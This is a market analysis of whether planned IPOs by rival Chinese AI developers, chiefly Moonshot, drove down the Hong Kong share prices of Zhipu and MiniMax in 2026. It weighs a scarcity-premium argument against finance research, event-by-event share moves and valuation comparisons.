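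MiniMax's cash offered some support for its share price. The company had about HK$10.3 billion at the end of June and raised HK$16 billion in July. After setting aside HK$6.5 billion to repay the bond, it would have had about HK$20 billion, equal to 35% of its market value on 22 October. The HK$20 billion does not account for its spending since June.

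## How much of the pressure came from the expected listings

The price war, low margins and a falling market could have pushed both shares down even if no rival had planned to list. During 2026 several analysts and journalists argued that the expected listings added to the pressure. In their view, investors had paid a scarcity premium for MiniMax and Zhipu as the only two listed Chinese model developers, and would stop paying it once they could buy shares in others.

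### The scarcity argument

A version of the argument appeared in June, after the first sharp fall, in Lee's *From scarcity to execution*, a commentary for the news site Bamboo Works. Lee wrote that scarcity had done more than financial results to support the two valuations. At its May high, Zhipu was worth more than 1,000 times its 2025 sales. Lee cited the UBS analyst Xiong Wei, who had noted that very few developers of language models were listed anywhere in the world. The two companies' small free floats raised the premium further. Lee thought the premium was fading because investors had begun to ask how much money the companies would need and when they would make a profit, an explanation that does not involve rivals' listings.

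In mid-June Felix Wang, head of technology research at the American firm Hedgeye, warned that IPOs by Moonshot and the big American developers could draw money away from Zhipu and MiniMax, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which drew on a Bloomberg report. Of the analysts Bloomberg tracked, only Wang had the equivalent of a sell rating on Zhipu. Zhipu's shares reached their record high a few days later. Investors had heard the warning and either did not believe it or thought Zhipu's new model mattered more.

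By August the argument had two parts. 吕 wrote that AI models were going from scarce to oversupplied, and so were the shares that investors could buy. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had filed for IPOs with the American securities regulator, adding to the listings expected in Hong Kong, and 吕 thought investors who had crowded into Zhipu and MiniMax would spread their money. Only the oversupply of shares depends on more companies listing. An oversupply of good models would reduce what Zhipu and MiniMax can charge even if every rival stayed private.

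Huang Lichong, president of the investment firm Huisheng International Capital, told the newspaper International Finance News in October that investors had paid a high price for the label of a Chinese model developer when Zhipu and MiniMax were the only ones listed in Hong Kong, but that robot makers, AI chip designers and software platforms were now listing too. By this account, even a company that builds no models can reduce the premium on the two stocks if it gives investors another way to bet on Chinese AI. Huang expected the premium to pass to developers with customers around the world and a prospect of lasting profits, which Zhipu and MiniMax could still become.

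### Objections to the argument

After MiniMax joined Zhipu on the exchange on 9 January, the number of listed Chinese model developers stayed at two until late October. During that time, Zhipu's shares rose to HK$2,980 in June and then fell 85%, closing at HK$460.80 on 22 October. The free float and expectations about future listings did change, but scarcity alone cannot account for both the rise and the fall.

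It also cannot explain why the two shares diverged in the spring, leaving Zhipu worth about five times as much as MiniMax by late June. 虎嗅 attributed the gap to how easily customers could replace each company's products and to differences in who would be free to sell the shares after July. Some investors bet on the gap by buying Zhipu and selling borrowed MiniMax shares. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, called this a very profitable trade and said Zhipu had the better model. A premium that moved both share prices by the same percentage would have made little difference to the profit.

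The premium may well have been large, but the shares also fell too far for its disappearance to be the only cause. If it were, investors at the peaks would have paid about 6.5 times what Zhipu's prospects were worth and 8.3 times what MiniMax's were worth. It would also mean that no premium was left by late October and that the companies' prospects had not changed despite the price cuts.

### What finance research has found

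Hsu, Reed and Rocholl (2010), in *The New Game in Town*, found that listed American companies' shares tended to fall when a competitor completed an IPO and to rise when one withdrew its offering. Their business results also worsened after a competitor's successful IPO. One explanation is that the newcomer uses its new money and reputation to take customers from them. But owners may also take a company public when its industry is about to become less profitable, in which case the companies already listed would have suffered anyway.

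To separate these explanations, Spiegel and Tookes (2020), in *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?*, modeled an industry in which a few companies compete over time. They fitted the model to data and used changes across all the rivals to estimate what would have happened without the IPO. They found that most of the changes in rivals' performance came from industry trends that also led companies to go public. Some IPOs did make the newly listed company a stronger competitor, but these were not the main cause of rivals' troubles.

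In 2026, Chinese AI developers faced rising training costs and falling prices, which hurt Zhipu's and MiniMax's margins and also gave Moonshot and DeepSeek a reason to seek more money. The rivals' listing plans and the fall in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares could therefore have occurred together even if neither caused the other.

An IPO can also affect companies that do not compete with the newcomer, because investors have to fit the new shares into their portfolios. Braun and Larrain (2009), in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, looked for this effect in 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002. They chose IPOs that raised more than $20 million in a month when no other company of that size listed in the same country. They asked which existing shares were the closest substitutes for the new one.

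A company has no share price before it lists, so Braun and Larrain could not directly measure how closely it moved with other shares. Instead, they used about 30 years of American data to rank industries by how closely their returns moved with those of the newcomer's industry, then divided each country's industries into four groups by rank. In the month of the IPO, the most similar group returned 0.66 percentage points less than the least similar. The two groups had the same return the following month, with no sign of the rebound that a temporary shortage of cash would have produced.

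Leaving out the newcomer's own industry made the result slightly stronger, so the effect did not depend on competition for customers. The effect was larger for bigger IPOs and in countries with weaker links to international markets. Hong Kong is open to foreign investors, which should reduce the effect there.

The average IPO in the sample raised $98 million, or 0.25% of the value of its national market. If the effect were proportional to the size of the offering, a 30% gap would require an IPO worth about 11% of the market. This is a crude extrapolation from groups of ordinary companies to two very volatile shares, but it suggests that investors selling shares to buy Moonshot's would normally lower the older developers' share prices by a few per cent at most.

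It is less clear when the pressure would come. Braun and Larrain found a clear effect only in the month of listing. They reasoned that selling similar shares in advance is risky because an IPO might not happen. American companies withdrew 885 IPOs between 1998 and 2006. On this view, most of the pressure from Moonshot's shares would come in early 2027 rather than October 2026. But their data lacked IPO announcement dates, so they could not check for an earlier reaction. They cite Newman and Rierson (2004), who found that a very large bond sale by Deutsche Telekom affected other European telecoms companies' bonds both when it was announced and when it took place.

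Evidence from mainland China also suggests that investors react early. Regulators there have suspended all new listings several times, delaying companies for reasons unrelated to any one industry. *Competitive Effects of IPOs* (2021) used these suspensions to separate the effect of competition from that of substitution between shares. It measured competition by the proportion of the IPO queue's value that belonged to each listed company's industry, and substitution by how closely the company's share price had moved with a portfolio representing the queue.

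Companies whose shares resembled those in the queue gained when regulators announced a suspension, so investors must have already priced in the new supply. Less profitable companies were also more sensitive to competition from the queue. Zhipu and MiniMax belong to this more exposed group because their losses exceed their revenue.

### Share prices after each report

Moonshot's IPO plan made news in July, September and October. The table shows MiniMax's and Zhipu's share prices from the day after Kimi K3's release until MiniMax fell below its IPO price. Several prices are calculated from percentage changes reported in newspapers, and Zhipu's price for 17 August is the lowest consistent with those changes.

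| Period | Listing news | Other news | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | None until the next day | Kimi K3 released on 16 July | −28.5% | −15.6% |
| 17 July to 17 August | Moonshot seeks investors' approval for an IPO | MiniMax joins Stock Connect | at least +8% | about +55% |
| 17 August to 7 October | Reported application, then a first-quarter target | Price cuts, Zhipu's second placement | at least −42% | about −28% |
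| 8 October | Bloomberg's report still fresh | Index at a two-year low | −7.6% | −13.7% |
| 8 to 22 October | Little new | Worldwide fall in technology shares, M3.1 Flash | −28% | −22% |

The shares fell on Friday 17 July, a day before the Chinese outlet PEdaily reported the likely timing of Moonshot's IPO, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. Investors already knew that Moonshot was considering Hong Kong, so a few may have sold because K3's success made a large IPO more likely. But K3 also shook technology shares around the world, including those of companies that another Hong Kong listing would not threaten.

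Moonshot's K3 model was a particular threat to Zhipu. Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests, a first for a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot charged about as much for it as Anthropic did for its mid-range Sonnet models. Zhipu had earned its high valuation in June as the Chinese developer closest to the American leaders, and Moonshot now had a better claim to that position. This would explain why Zhipu's shares fell almost twice as far as those of MiniMax, which had not held that position.

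Both shares rose after the listing report, although Moonshot took a step toward an IPO on 29 July by registering as a joint-stock company with Yang as chairman. By 17 August MiniMax had gained about 55% from its 17 July close, helped by its entry into Stock Connect and by the end of the heaviest selling after its lock-up. Without those two changes the listing news might have held its shares back, but any such effect was too small to stop the recovery.

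The fall in early September fits the scarcity argument better. Zhipu's shares traded at HK$1,230 on 1 September, LatePost reported Moonshot's application the next day, and by 11 September the price had fallen 36%. But over the same days, other companies were rapidly taking over the hosting of Zhipu's new model, DeepSeek cut its prices on 10 September, and Zhipu was about to sell more shares. The application also confirmed a plan that had been public since July, and a fall of more than a third would be a very strong reaction to that alone.

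On 8 October, within days of Bloomberg's report that Moonshot was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, Zhipu fell 7.61% and MiniMax 13.74%. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2.89% to its lowest level since September 2024, according to International Finance News. Zhipu lagged the index by 4.7 percentage points and MiniMax by 10.9. The gap with the rest of the index is slightly wider because the index includes both companies.

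Besides Moonshot, two other events might help explain why MiniMax fell more than Zhipu. On 6 October, Kuaishou was reported to have chosen banks for an IPO of Kling AI, its video-generation business, which competes with MiniMax's Hailuo. That would also be a listing effect. But a further block of MiniMax shares was due to leave lock-up in October, which would have the same result and is unrelated to the expected listings.

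The two companies lost about $4.8 billion in market value on 8 October, $3.2 billion more than if they had fallen in line with the index. Even if the expected listings caused all of that extra loss, it was less than 2% of the $187 billion the companies had lost from their highs by 22 October. They had lost about $28 billion on 17 July, the day after K3's release.

Investors may take longer than a day to react to news, so a more generous estimate would count everything lost after 17 July. That was about $40 billion, or a fifth of the total, but it also includes the effects of the price war, Zhipu's second placement and the weak market. Zhipu's shares were already much cheaper by then, so expected listings could have been a larger part of its autumn fall than of the whole decline.

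Shares with no connection to Moonshot also fell. On the morning of 22 October several recently listed companies dropped more than 10%, including Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the nickel producer Lygend, 证券时报 reported. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax fell that far. The newspaper blamed the falls on investors' lower appetite for risk and the end of cornerstone investors' lock-ups.

### Adding Moonshot to the group

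Braun and Larrain compared each IPO with an entire national market. The effect could be much larger if funds set aside a fixed sum for AI model developers, because Moonshot would be very large relative to that group. Its last private valuation was $50 billion. On 22 October, Zhipu was worth about $28.8 billion and MiniMax $7.3 billion, for a total of $36.1 billion.

Suppose a fund keeps $100 million in listed Chinese model developers and divides it according to their market value. On 22 October it would have held about $80 million of Zhipu and $20 million of MiniMax. If Moonshot listed at a market value of $50 billion, the group would be worth $86.1 billion and Moonshot would make up 58% of it. The fund would have to sell 58% of its Zhipu and MiniMax shares to keep its holdings in proportion to market value.

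Most of Moonshot's shares would not be for sale, though. Zhipu and MiniMax each sold around 9% of their shares in their IPOs, and Moonshot would sell 10% if it raised $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation. If the fund counted only those shares, Moonshot would make up 12% of the group, and the fund would sell just 12% of its older holdings.

That figure is too low because it excludes Moonshot's locked-up shares but includes the locked-up shares of Zhipu and MiniMax. After Zhipu's September placement, investors could trade about 79 million Zhipu shares and 197 million MiniMax shares. At 22 October prices, these were worth roughly $8.7 billion, excluding any MiniMax shares released that month. If $5 billion of Moonshot shares were added, they would make up 36% of the combined value.

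| Share of the group | Before Moonshot | With all Moonshot shares | With only the shares it sells | Tradable shares of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 79.9% | 33.5% | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax | 20.1% | 8.4% | 17.7% | 29.6% |
| Moonshot | | 58.1% | 12.2% | 36.4% |

Index funds usually count only tradable shares, so the last column is the most realistic guide to what they would eventually do. Moonshot's share of the group would be smaller at first because cornerstone investors could not sell. If they took 60% of the offering, roughly as in the January IPOs, only $2 billion of Moonshot shares would trade on the first day, or about 19% of the group.

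Few investors keep such a strict budget. Many would pay for Moonshot with cash or by selling shares in Tencent, chipmakers or American companies. But even modest sales of Zhipu and MiniMax could matter. If buyers raised $1 billion of the $5 billion by selling the two stocks, they would be selling 11% of the companies' tradable shares. On the day MiniMax's lock-up ended, the five brokers that sold the most MiniMax stock on a net basis had combined net sales of only about $160 million, and the price fell 18%.

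Moonshot's IPO could put real pressure on the two shares when it happens. But in October it was still at least two months away, and the market had already absorbed a much larger supply from Zhipu and MiniMax themselves. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, put the shares leaving lock-up in July at $11.5 billion. Together with the roughly $11 billion the companies raised from new shares and bonds, that is more than four times the size of Moonshot's planned offering. If extra supply pushed the shares down in 2026, most of that supply came from the two companies.

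### The three valuations compared

A newly listed company's price can also change how investors value the older shares. Moonshot's sales grew quickly after K3 came out. Its ARR rose from about $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August and might reach $2 billion by December, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

| | Value | ARR, August | Value divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
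| Zhipu, 22 October | $28.8 billion | $1.6 billion | 18 |
| MiniMax, 22 October | $7.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 9 |
| Moonshot, early October | $50 billion | more than $1 billion | just under 50 |

On Rhodium's figures, Zhipu was nearly as expensive as Moonshot in early September. Its share price then fell by more than half, while Moonshot's private valuation did not change. If Moonshot went public at $50 billion, Zhipu and MiniMax would look cheap in a comparison based on ARR, whereas shareholders would fear that a rival's IPO would make their shares look expensive.

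At their highs, Zhipu was worth about 749 times its revenue over the 12 months to June and MiniMax 317 times, according to a calculation by Wang Daiming published by 虎嗅. By 22 October, Zhipu's multiple had already fallen to about a sixth of that level and MiniMax's to about a seventh. The high starting multiples made both shares vulnerable to almost any bad news, including news of rivals' listings.

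Public investors might not accept Moonshot's private valuation of $50 billion. At Zhipu's October multiple of 18, ARR of $1 billion would support a valuation of only $18 billion, and the $2 billion forecast for December would support $36 billion. Moonshot would need ARR of about $2.8 billion to reach $50 billion at that multiple, though faster growth could justify a higher multiple than Zhipu's. If Moonshot had to list well below $50 billion, the comparison would be much less favorable to MiniMax and Zhipu shares.

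The comparison also depends on margins. Huang argued that investors should look at what Moonshot keeps after paying for cloud computing, running its models and giving partners their share of sales. If Zhipu's first-half gross margin of 26.4% also applied to its August ARR, the company was worth about 68 times its annual gross profit in October. To match that multiple at a $50 billion valuation, Moonshot would need a gross margin of about 73% on ARR of $1 billion, which is higher than Rhodium's estimate for Anthropic, or about 37% on ARR of $2 billion. Investors will not know which case is closer until Moonshot publishes a prospectus.

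### How weak shares affect the rivals' plans

Falling share prices also make it harder for rivals to list. Banks usually price an IPO by comparing the company with similar listed ones, so each fall in Zhipu and MiniMax shares weakens the case for valuing Moonshot at $50 billion. These falls may be one reason for Moonshot's interest in Shanghai, which Ruberry reported in September.

The long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong was another source of pressure. The exchange handled 879 applications in the first nine months of 2026, including 378 left over from the previous year, and 118 companies listed in that time. The IPOs raised HK$388 billion. Twenty of the companies listed under Hong Kong's special rules for technology businesses and raised a total of HK$37.2 billion. Moonshot alone hoped to raise about HK$39 billion, more than those twenty combined.

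MiniMax's falling share price also made its own listing in Shanghai harder. Because MiniMax is registered in the Cayman Islands, it needs either a market value of at least 200 billion yuan, or one of at least 20 billion yuan and technology that regulators recognise as its own and world-leading, 虎嗅 explained in June. MiniMax was worth about 150 billion yuan then and about 49 billion yuan on 22 October. It could not meet the first condition, so it depended on the regulators' judgement of its models at a time when investors doubted them.

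Rivals did not rush to withdraw, however. Moonshot increased the sum it hoped to raise even as Zhipu's shares were falling. Its private funding round in July had sought $1–2 billion and attracted more than $3.5 billion, partly because K3 was selling well and partly, in Huang's view, because investors wanted shares before the IPO. Kuaishou hoped to raise at least $1 billion for Kling and planned to apply in early 2027. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had said in July that the company would list in Hong Kong in 2027, and Baichuan's founder had said in January that it might start preparing that year.

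If weak prices delay these listings, Zhipu and MiniMax will remain the only two listed developers for longer. The scarcity argument implies that their shares should then recover some of the lost premium, unless whatever delayed the rivals is also driving investors away from all AI developers.
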